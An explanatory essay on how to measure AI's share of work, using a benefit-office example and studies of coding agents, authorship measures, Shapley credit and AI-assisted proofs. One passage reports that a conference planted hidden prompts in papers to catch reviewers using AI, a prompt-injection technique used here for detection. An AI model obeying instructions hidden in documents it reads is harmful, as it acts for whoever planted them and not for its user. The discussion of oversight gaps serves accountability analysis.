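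In September OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's six categories. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. All the categories had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training and evaluation runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction". AI may well do hardly any of the planning, since OpenAI reports that people still set the research priorities, but the token count is weak evidence for this. A decision to drop a research project can fit in one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines, so planning would use a small fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it. To find AI's share of planning, OpenAI would have to compare the plans that agents made with the plans that people made.

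### Amdahl's law

If AI takes over work that takes up 90% of a project's hours, the project can go at most ten times faster. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours' worth of the work instantly. The person still needs 10 hours for the rest, and no improvement to the AI system will shorten that. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it for computers in the 1960s.

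If AI takes over work that used to fill a fraction *p* of the original time, and does it *s* times as fast as a person, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 90% and an AI system ten times as fast as a person, the project becomes only 5.3 times as fast. In the benefit office, the time spent on an application fell from 60 minutes to 26, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even an instantaneous AI system would only raise that to 2.4.

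The law can also be used backwards to check a claimed speed-up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. For projects they would have worked on anyway, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, as without AI. For that to be right, AI must have removed at least three-quarters of the time those projects would have taken. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

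The *p* in the formula is a fraction of time, so a share of lines of code can't be used in its place. If an engineer used to spend 30% of the week writing code, with every line taking equally long, and AI now writes 90% of that code instantly, the engineer saves 27% of the week and becomes about 1.4 times as fast. In October 2025 a writer for Redwood Research guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, but for a different reason. The writer argued that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Both effects could occur at once.

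Amdahl's law also assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size, but it often grows. West cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers that compares periods of low and high AI adoption within the same organisations. Under high adoption, developers completed roughly three times as many coding tasks, but the average time a proposed change spent in review also tripled. Faros sells software for making such measurements, so it has an interest in the result, though Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If 5 of the 10 human hours in the 100-hour project were review, and review took three times as long, people would spend 20 hours on the project and it would be five times faster instead of ten.

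Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

Measures closer to the final result tend to show smaller gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, and its researchers thought they produced four times as much. METR, an outside assessor, found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The three figures come from different months and measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI had greatly sped up some parts of the work and others hardly at all.

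### The trouble with weighting by value

Time, cost and length can all give a trivial step more weight than a crucial one. Weighting each step by its value would avoid this, but in many cases there is no figure for that value.

Suppose that a completed benefit application is worth $1,000 to the applicant and that all five steps are necessary. For example, the office can't calculate the payment without the extracted data, and it can't pay without the calculation and the decision. If a step's value is the amount lost by removing it, each step is worth $1,000, and the five values add up to $5,000 even though the whole application is worth only $1,000.

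The formula still gives a result with these weights. The AI system did $3,000 worth of steps out of $5,000, or 60%, the same as its share by number of steps. If the manager splits the letter into four parts, each of them necessary, the share by value rises to 75%, as the share by number did. Weighting by value was supposed to stop the result from depending on an arbitrary list of steps, but here it gives the same result as counting the steps.

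The same difficulty arises in AI research. OpenAI notes that a failure at any part of the research process "can constrain the entire loop". Anthropic considers the objection that choosing which problems to work on, which people still mostly do, matters most. It replies that most progress comes from incremental work of a kind that Claude now does well. If both are necessary, showing that one would be useless without the other doesn't settle which matters more. In OpenAI's interviews, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but producing the model required both those ideas and the code and experiments to test them.

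One way around this is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question of this kind. The Rundown AI reports that the median answer was that three months with the most advanced agents would be worth giving up 40% of the team's staff. This is an exchange rate at the current mix of people and agents, so it doesn't mean that agents contribute 40% of the value. A team that would give up four of its ten members for agents might refuse to give up the other six on any terms, because somebody has to direct the agents.

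Weighting by price doesn't solve the problem either. Once software can write a decision letter for a few cents, the market price of a letter will tend to fall towards that amount. AI's share of the application would then shrink as AI became better and cheaper at its part, even though applicants would need the letter as much as before.

Researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how much of the overall progress in AI is due to AI's own research. METR (2026) points out that this requires also estimating what human research and computing power contributed. The evidence comes late too, because an improvement has to show up in a model before anyone can measure it.

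Value weights do work for parts that are useful on their own. If the AI system adds a one-page summary to each file, the manager can ask what the office would pay for it, because the application is complete without it. A manager can also compare small changes to necessary steps. If ten more minutes on the supporting documents would prevent $50 of wrong payments, and ten more minutes on the letter would save $5 in phone calls from confused applicants, the next ten minutes should go to the documents. But those amounts are the value of a little more checking or editing. They can't be added up to give the value of the whole step, because the first ten minutes of checking may be worth far more than the last.

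## Separating decisions, execution and checking

Counting the words in the decision letter credits the benefit office's AI system with 100% of the work on the application, although it had no part in deciding whether the applicant gets any money. Measures based on output tend to miss other kinds of contribution, such as making that decision.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines do together into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A collision alarm in a car, for example, automates the first two and leaves the driver to decide and act.

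| Function | Steps in the benefit application | AI share by human-equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Extract the data (AI system, 10 minutes) | 100% |
| Analysing it | Check the documents (caseworker, 15 minutes); calculate the entitlement (AI system, 5 minutes) | 25% |
| Deciding | Review the file and decide (caseworker, 10 minutes) | 0% |
| Acting | Draft the letter (AI system, 20 minutes) | 100% |

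The office's overall share of 58% is the average of these four figures, weighted by minutes, but none of the four is close to it. Sorting the steps takes some judgment. The caseworker has to read the payslips before comparing them with the form. If reading takes 5 of the 15 minutes and is counted as acquiring information, the AI share of acquiring information drops to 67% and its share of analysis rises to 33%.

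This model has no separate row for checking, which shows up mainly in how far the office has automated the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues measure that on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 10 it decides and acts without involving people. If the AI system started putting "award" or "refuse" at the top of each file, the office would move from level 1 to level 4 or 5, but a table that records only who signed the decision would still show 0%. The move from level 5 to level 6 is a large one, because if the caseworker is away for a week, no letters go out at level 5 and all of them do at level 6.

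### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a simpler division, into planning and execution, to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorts them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then assigns each decision to the user or to Claude. This gives each session one decision share for planning and another for execution, each being the fraction of those decisions that one party made.

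On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the rest, including about 30% of the planning decisions, so it did more than carry out instructions.

Anthropic reports the planning and execution shares separately, and merging them would be a mistake. Suppose a session has ten planning decisions and ten execution decisions. At the average rates, people make 9 of the 20, or 45%. If a longer program takes 40 execution decisions, people make 15 of the 50, or 30%, although they have as much control over the project as before. Even within one kind, a list of decisions has the same weakness as a list of tasks, because choosing a database and naming a file could each count as one decision.

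Anthropic also counted Claude's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude took an average of about ten actions per prompt. It took about eight in sessions where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The number of actions is therefore related to who makes the decisions, but it is a poor substitute for measuring that directly.

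Such counts are especially misleading for skilled users. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Claude did more for the experts by volume, but the experts seem to have contributed more to the result. When Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, against 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. A short, precise instruction can account for much of what follows it. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

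Checking the classifier is difficult. Anthropic compared its sorting of sessions by type of work with automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. But those records can't show who chose the approach. Anthropic's classifiers also agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but that could be because both tend to credit the user. Human labels may not resolve this, because many sessions are too long and complex for a person to label reliably.

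The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as when a script starts Claude and nobody is there to answer its questions. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so their share of planning across all Claude Code use is probably lower than the study's 70%. But someone wrote the script, and it isn't obvious whether to count a plan made once and run a thousand times as one human decision or a thousand.

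### Tracing where a requirement came from

A classifier that assigns each decision to one party has trouble with ideas that one party starts and the other finishes. Suppose the AI system asks whether the letter should mention the deadline for appeals, and the caseworker tells it to give the exact date. The caseworker made the decision, but might never have thought of the deadline without the question.

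Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a tool called COTRACE to record both kinds of influence. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each specific enough that a reader can say yes or no to whether the result meets it. "The letter gives the exact appeal deadline" would be one. Language models do the analysis in stages:

1. They split each message into single actions, and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither.
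2. They extract the requirements and note who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. They look for earlier actions that influenced each requirement, and score the connection at 4 or 5 if it was direct and 1 to 3 if it was indirect.

The software then adds up the scores for each party and role. If the caseworker's instruction about the deadline scores 5 and the AI system's question scores 2, the AI system gets 2/7, or 29%, of the credit for shaping that requirement. If its question scored 1, its share would be 17%, and if it scored 3, 38%. The scores rank strong hints above weak ones, but nothing establishes that a strong hint should count for three-fifths as much as an instruction.

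Kim and colleagues ran COTRACE on 638 real conversations with chatbots from four companies, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal, but they contributed more as the goals became more specific. In three of the task types, they contributed between 33% and 47% of the individual requirements. Who set the goal therefore depends on whether one counts the overall request, such as "analyse this data", or the specific requirements the analysis had to meet. The OpenAI conversations used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the Google ones used Gemini 2.5 and earlier, so these percentages describe older chatbots.

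COTRACE counts only what somebody states in the conversation, so it misses choices that an AI agent makes without stating them, such as which method to use. In logs from an agent system, the models contributed only 5–18% of the requirements in the same three types of task. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents show less initiative in shaping goals, even though they act more independently. In simulations, however, making the agent send a message before each use of a tool raised its direct contribution to requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of that rise may be real, since an agent that explains its plan has more chances to suggest things, but some may come from choices the agent was already making without stating them.

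The user's style matters at least as much. When Kim and colleagues had a simulated user give only vague hints, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. This increase didn't obviously help or hurt the work, since the number of requirements created in a session barely correlated with output quality.

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted more than 90% of the goals, requirements and connections that COTRACE had extracted. This check can catch requirements that the tool invented, but not those it missed. The results also depend on which language model is used as the judge. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% to it. Larger models agreed more closely with GPT-5.2.

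Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to plan a trip with an AI model and rate each party's contribution from 1 to 5, before and after seeing COTRACE's analysis of the conversation. On average, participants' ratings of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points, while their ratings of their own part in shaping the goals rose by only 0.2, although individual goal ratings moved up or down by an average of one point. If COTRACE was right, participants had mainly overestimated how much of the work they had carried out. But they may simply have moved their ratings towards the tool's numbers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and ten frequent AI users are a small group to generalise from.

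One participant used the model's suggestions as a menu and objected that the tool missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". The complaint seems fair, because someone who weighs six options for ten minutes can type the same reply as someone who takes the first one.

People who see the same pattern in the evidence may still draw different conclusions from it. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used COTRACE to review a student's conversations with an AI model. They broadly agreed on how the student had used the model, but one gave the work a mark of 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

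### What edits to a draft reveal

A simpler approach is to compare the AI's draft with the final version and credit the person with the changes. *Making AI Drafts Count* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) did this for audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Thirty beginners each described five short videos, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Comparing only the two texts would miss some of an editor's work, because an editor can improve a draft without changing a word, by moving a clip so that it doesn't overlap the dialogue or by pausing the video while the narration plays.

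Their Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index therefore scores how much of each AI-written clip survives the editing:

retention = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the editor changed nothing. The text term combines wording, meaning and style, and the playback term records whether the video pauses for the clip. Longer clips count for more, deleted clips have a retention of 0, and the editor gets full credit for any clip they insert. If an editor keeps a clip's words, playback and voice but moves it far enough to halve its timing score, retention is 0.775 and the editor gets credit for 22.5% of the clip. A text comparison would give them no credit.

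The extra terms added little. When Do and colleagues tested the index against the time people spent on each video, the rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a plain measure of how much the text had changed. The voice term couldn't improve the correlation, because everyone in the study used the synthetic voice. Measuring text alone can miss real work in this field, but the study doesn't show that it misses most of that work.

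The quality of the draft had a much larger effect on the shares. With drafts from a carefully designed system, the index put AI's share of the result at 93%, and people took about 14 minutes per video. With drafts from a one-line prompt, AI's share was 67%, and people took about 31 minutes. The human share was almost five times as large with the worse drafts, partly because people had to delete about 11 clips per video instead of one, largely to remove repetition. An office could therefore increase the human contribution it reports by using worse software.

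The most valuable edits can be very small. One draft for an origami video said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90. Correcting the number hardly changes the index, but a blind viewer who followed the uncorrected draft would fold the paper wrongly. Only one of the 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience video, two of 15 editors revised a description that put a circle in the wrong part of a neuron. A retention of 93% therefore includes mistakes the editors missed as well as text they were right to keep.

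Careful checking can also leave no edits. If an applicant's documents are in order, the caseworker spends 15 minutes checking them and changes nothing in the file. A measure based on edits would give the caseworker a score of zero, the same as a colleague who ticked the box without looking.

### Interventions

An intervention occurs when a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an AI system during a task. Counting interventions shows some of the help people still have to provide, including help that can't be seen in the finished work, such as telling the system to abandon a failing approach.

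OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a human would take to do the same work. A classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

This figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's October result, that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without anyone stepping in, because the October percentage is a share of all delegated tasks, including failures. If 80% of the tasks succeeded in October, 45 of every 80 successes (56%) involved an intervention. That would still be "more than half", so there may have been no improvement between the two results.

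A rate per task also depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of needing help during each hour's worth of work. The chance of an intervention is then 15% for a one-hour task and 62% for a six-hour task (1 − 0.85⁶). If an organisation gives its agents longer tasks, a larger share of these tasks will be interrupted, even when the agents are as reliable as before.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was already writing most of the lab's production code. Both can be true because an engineer might write one sentence choosing an approach and leave the AI system to write 300 lines. Counting lines would credit AI with all the code, but the change would still belong in the 88%. Routine approval presumably doesn't count as steering,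 since Google's engineers review its AI-generated code and including those reviews would push the figure close to 100%.

Interventions also differ in whether they indicate a failure by the AI system. A researcher may redirect the agent halfway through a task because they changed their mind, without finding fault in its work. Another may take over a task that the agent would have finished well. A simple count gives each of these the same weight as rescuing a project that was about to fail.

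A low intervention rate is even harder to interpret. If people step in only when they notice a mistake, then:

intervention rate = error rate × fraction of errors that people notice

Suppose two benefit offices each handle 1,000 applications a month. In the first, the AI system makes a mistake in 20 letters, and the caseworkers catch all of them. In the second, it makes a mistake in 200 letters, and the caseworkers catch 20. Both offices report an intervention rate of 2%, but the second sends out 180 wrong letters.

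The intervention rate can also fall because people are busier. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. Someone watching four agents has less attention to give each one, so interventions per task could drop even if the agents haven't changed. The rate could also fall because people have learned to give better instructions, as the experts in Anthropic's study seem to have done.

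To tell competence from inattention, someone has to recheck the letters that nobody changed. If a second caseworker carefully rechecks 50 of these letters in each office, they should find no mistakes in the first office and mistakes in about nine letters in the second.

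## Dividing credit when each party depends on the other

Edit histories and decision logs record what the caseworker and the AI system each did, but not how much each changed the result. Counterfactual credit is based on how the result would have differed without a given contributor. If this method always gave a definite answer, there would be one true AI share, and different units and weights would just be better or worse ways of estimating it.

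The argument that a true share exists has three premises:

1. The result has a measurable value.
2. It is possible to isolate each party's effect on that value.
3. The effects add up to the whole.

Suppose the benefit office has one week to clear a backlog of 100 similar applications, and the value of the week's work is the number of correct decisions. Working alone at an hour per application, the caseworker would make 40 correct decisions. The AI system alone, with nobody checking the documents, would get 30 right. Together, with a little overtime, they can get through all 100, because each application then takes only 25 minutes of the caseworker's time.

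The value is easy to measure here, but the argument also requires a value for what each party would have produced alone. That value depends on whether partial work is usable, since 40 complete decisions are worth something to 40 applicants, while two-fifths of a decision letter may be worth nothing.

Isolating each party's effect is fairly easy when all the contributors are software, because a computer can repeat the work without one of them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of AI agents, credits each worker agent with the score of a run minus the score without that agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) samples alternative runs with some of an agent's actions replaced. Even with software, some credit is set by convention. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the agent that plans the work gets a multiple of its workers' average positive credit, which avoids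 having to test what the team would do without a plan.

Repeating a task without one of the parties is harder when that party is a person, because a caseworker who has read the AI system's draft can't then write the letter as if they hadn't. The office could give some files to caseworkers with the software and others to caseworkers without it, which would produce a good average over many files but not a figure for any one file. The office would also have to decide what "without the caseworker" means, since it might have borrowed a colleague from another team if the caseworker had been unavailable.

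Even when measured perfectly, the effects of removing each party don't always add up to the whole. Removing the caseworker would lose 70 of the 100 correct decisions and removing the AI system would lose 60, which adds up to 130. Working separately, the two would make 70 correct decisions in total, so the other 30 require both. Removing either one loses those 30, so the sum counts them twice. The problem is worst when every contributor is essential. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in their course slides, *The Shapley Value*, that each contributor's marginal contribution is then the entire result.

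### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join the work, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Who starts | Caseworker adds | AI system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 40 | 60 |
| AI system | 70 | 30 |
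| Average | 55 | 45 |

The caseworker's share is 55% and the AI share is 45%. With two contributors, this is the same as letting each keep what they would have achieved alone and splitting the remaining 30 equally. For *n* contributors, if *v*(*S*) is the value that a group *S* would produce, contributor *i* gets:

credit of *i* = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

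The factorials count how often that group would already be at work when *i* arrives.

The best argument for this method is Shapley's proof that it is the only rule that meets four conditions most people would accept. The rule must assign all the value to the contributors, give equal credit to contributors who always make the same difference, give no credit to a contributor who never makes any difference, and make the credit for two separate pieces of work equal the sum of the credits for each. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) extends the proof to work that people could have done in several different ways.

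The Shapley value also gives credit for small actions with large effects, which a count of words or hours would miss. If two departments are splitting the cost of shared software, and both know what they would do without it, the Shapley value is probably the fairest formula available.

But it is a poor description of who did the work. Suppose the manager extends the deadline to two weeks, so the caseworker alone could now make 80 correct decisions. The caseworker and the AI system still handle every file as before and finish in the first week. Yet the caseworker's share rises to 75% and the AI share falls to 25%, because the office could now have done more without the AI system.

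If neither party can achieve anything alone, each gets half the credit, no matter what each did. This would happen if the law required a caseworker's signature and only the software could open the application forms. The caseworker would get half the credit whether they spent 25 minutes or 25 seconds on each file.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the office used two AI products, one to open the forms and one to write the letters, and needed both, the two products and the caseworker would each get a third. The AI share would rise from 50% to 67% because the office bought two products instead of one.

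A Shapley share therefore needs its baseline published next to it, as in "45% for the AI system, given a one-week deadline, 40 correct decisions without the AI system and 30 without the caseworker". Readers can then recompute the share for a different deadline. Otherwise, a fall from 45% to 25% could mean that the AI system got worse, the caseworker got better, or the manager changed the deadline.

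Dividing credit fairly can also give people a reason to do worse work. Suppose an engineer can either build a clumsy tool by hand, worth 10, or have an AI system build one worth 100 to which the engineer adds nothing. The Shapley value gives the engineer 10 for the first and 0 for the second, so an engineer who wants credit will build the clumsy one. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the same problem affects every rule that hands out all the value, gives nothing to people who could never have made a difference, and meets a weaker version of the adding-up condition. Dropping that last condition solves the problem. The rule could then split the credit equally between everyone who matters to at least one version of the tool. The engineer would get 5 for the clumsy tool and 50 for the good one, which is a lot of credit for adding nothing. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this solution to scientific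 citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge contributions without putting numbers on them.

### Measuring the human part of a text

Nobody can say what a person and an AI model would each have written alone for every document, but a language model's probabilities offer a substitute. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Predictable text has low surprisal. They calculate it with and without the person's input:

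human contribution = 1 − (surprisal given the input ÷ surprisal without it)

If a text's surprisal is 200 without the prompt and 80 with it, the prompt accounts for 60% of the text's information, and the person gets 60% of the credit.

Xie and colleagues had AI models write abstracts, news articles, patent summaries and poems from less and less human input: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title and, except for the poems, just a subject. The scores for human contribution fell as the input decreased, as expected. When human judges chose which of two texts had more human input, their choices matched the scores in 96% of 1,500 pairs, though the researchers used only pairs whose scores were more than ten points apart. In real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one for creative writing scored 16.14%.

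The precision of likelihood-based scores is misleading. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to prompts that otherwise contained little more than a title, and asked the AI model to copy them into the article. These prompts scored higher than ones that supplied the article's key ideas. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scoring software saw the whole prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes. The codes are easy to spot, and subtler versions using rare words raised the score little or not at all. But the result shows that the measure weights each stretch of text by its surprisal, or how hard it is to predict, so a string that is hard to guess and easy to copy earns a lot of credit, whatever it means.

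The opposite error is more worrying for the benefit office. Suppose the caseworker reads the file and types one word, "refuse", and the AI system writes the letter. If awarding and refusing were equally likely beforehand, that word accounts for at most 0.7 nats of surprisal (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Amin and colleagues put fluent AI prose at about one nat per token, so a letter of 250 tokens carries about 250 nats, and the caseworker gets 0.3% of the credit despite deciding whether somebody can pay their rent. A random ten-digit reference number typed in by the caseworker would add 23 nats, or about 9%.

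*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tries to measure ideas instead of wording. It gives the example of a peer reviewer who finds several specific flaws in a paper and asks an AI model to turn them into a full review. The AI model writes most of the words, but the journal needs to know the flaws. The paper's method extracts a list of facts from a document and has a language model rebuild the document from fewer and fewer of them. The score is the fraction of facts that must be removed before the rebuilt document is no more surprising than one written from the task description alone. The median score was 0.7 for 100 newspaper articles and 0.0 for AI articles written from the same headlines.

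This baseline is much better because it measures what the person added beyond what anyone could get by typing in the headline. Translating an article into Korean and back with an AI model hardly changed the results. But a single decisive idea still earns little credit. If one fact out of 20 is original and the rest are predictable, removing that fact may be enough, and the document scores about 0.1. The method also measures surprise rather than truth, so a reviewer who invented a bizarre flaw would presumably get more credit than one who confirmed that an ordinary-looking proof was correct.

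### Credit for AI-assisted proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, so Claude's share of the lines must be close to 100%.

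In Alpöge's own account, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in a simpler area of mathematics and steered it towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other accounts divide the credit differently. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Claude first in the title of *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and asks in a section heading how much Alpöge mattered. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, however, Alpöge says he discovered the proof "working with Claude".

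The Shapley value doesn't settle how to divide credit between Claude and Alpöge. If neither could have found the proof alone, each gets half, regardless of anything in Alpöge's account. If Claude had a 50% chance of finding it without Alpöge, and he had no chance without Claude, Claude's share is 75%. Anthropic could estimate Claude's chance by running the same model on the problem many times with only generic instructions, provided the model hadn't seen the proof. But this would measure how replaceable Alpöge was, not what he did.

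Another piece of work by Claude, on the Riemann zeta function, shows how much these measures can differ. Anthropic says that the person mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. The messages contained no mathematics, so a measure of information would give the person almost no credit. If Claude would have given up without them, and the person could have done nothing without Claude, the Shapley value would give the person half the credit. If a script that sent "keep going" every hour would have worked just as well, the person added nothing to what was already available.

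Some researchers simply describe what they did. Mahdavifar and Beirami used AI to prove the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, a problem in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026), a survey of recent AI-assisted results in that field, reports that Mahdavifar and Beirami credited AI systems with producing the main proof under their broad direction. For an extension of the result, the two researchers chose the constructions and the computational questions themselves. This description is more informative than any percentage. A hiring committee, for example, would know not to credit the two researchers with the details of the main proof.

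### Describing roles instead of percentages

Tian and Narayanan argue that researchers should generally report AI's contribution this way. They consider a percentage split extremely hard to calculate and unnecessary. One of their objections is that time, text, number of proof steps, originality and importance all give different numbers. Stating the unit and weight deals with that. Their other objection is that the contributions can depend on each other. A person may simplify a problem in a way that lets an AI model prove a lemma (an intermediate result), which in turn lets the person finish the proof. This objection is harder to answer because no choice of weights can separate such contributions.

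One proposal is to describe who did what at four stages. In two of its examples, Wu answered a question about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Papailiopoulos calculated close limits on how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits.

| Stage | Wu's entropy result | Papailiopoulos's channel result |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | People | People |
| Finding the solution | GPT-5.6 Sol, with Wu guiding it | AI agents, with Papailiopoulos steering |
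| Checking the reasoning | Wu | No complete check by a person when released |
| Writing it up | Wu, who simplified the proof | AI agents, with Papailiopoulos directing |

Both proofs came mainly from AI, so both might score 80% or 90% on a measure of who found the solution. Only the table gives a reader reason to be more careful with the second. Papailiopoulos said he did not fully understand that proof, which is partly why Tian and Narayanan inferred that nobody had fully checked its reasoning.

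They also keep the origin of an idea separate from its verification. If an AI model supplies a lemma and the authors check it, the lemma is still the AI model's contribution. Even a short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle.

Role descriptions also have weaknesses. They depend on what people choose to disclose, and Tian and Narayanan couldn't tell how researchers had used AI to find the solution for 11 of the 24 results in their table. A benefits agency also can't read 10,000 descriptions to find out whether its caseworkers are doing less than last year, but it can count how many describe people in a given role. People posed or selected the problem in all the cases that Tian and Narayanan surveyed, for example. That 100% is a sound measure because it counts the pieces of work in which people played a certain role, without dividing any single piece between a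 person and an AI system.

### Credit and responsibility

Measured by human-equivalent time, the AI system does 58% of the work on the benefit application. If the applicant appeals against a refusal, the caseworker can't answer for only the other 42%. Unlike shares of credit, responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%, so the caseworker and the manager who chose the software can each owe the applicant a full explanation.

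In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper on accountability, Ye (2026) calls the main danger "unowned judgment", in which AI shapes an evaluation or decision and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. A peer reviewer who submits an AI model's objections without being able to defend them is still formally responsible for the review. Another reviewer might check such objections against the paper and agree with them, yet the AI share of the two reviews could be identical. Tools such as COTRACE can trace where an objection came from, but they can't show whether the reviewer understands it.

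Detecting AI use doesn't help much with dividing credit either. Ye describes how ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions in response. The prompts could reveal that a reviewer had used an AI model, but not which judgments the reviewer had left to it.

Credit can also fall while responsibility stays the same. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. A journalist who checks every fact and stands behind the article may still lose credit by admitting that an AI model drafted it. If an organisation treats the human share as a measure of merit, its staff have a reason to hide the information needed to calculate it.

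Ye recommends "judgment ownership checkpoints", decisions for which a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. In the benefit office, the obvious checkpoint is the decision to award or refuse the benefit, whether a person or an AI did the calculation and wrote the letter. The Riemann proof shows how someone could vouch for a result without being able to explain it. The Lean checks give mathematicians excellent grounds to say that the theorem is true, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. An applicant who has lost their income needs a reason they can dispute, so certifying that the decision is correct wouldn't be enough.

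Ye's proposal rests on illustrative cases, and there is no evidence yet that such checkpoints work. A caseworker can sign a statement of ownership as quickly as any other form, and even a legal duty to review the file doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. The office could check whether caseworkers know the files by choosing a few refusals each month and asking those who signed them to explain the reasons from the applicants' documents, without looking at the letters.

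## Auditing a claimed AI share

Suppose the agency that runs the benefit office announces that AI wrote 80% of the decision letters it sent last year. Its other offices have the same software, but staff there can still write a letter themselves. An auditor could check the claim in six steps:

1. Fix the definition. The auditor writes down the unit, weight, boundary and credit rule before seeing any results. Here, every letter sent counts once, and AI gets the credit if the software wrote the first full draft and at least half of its wording survived.
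2. List all the work, including drafts that staff threw away and letters that outside contractors wrote.
3. Draw a random sample from that list.
4. Reconstruct who did what for each letter in the sample, preferably from two kinds of evidence that different people control.
5. Estimate how often the reconstruction is wrong, by checking some of the letters by hand.
6. Report a range, with the definition next to it.

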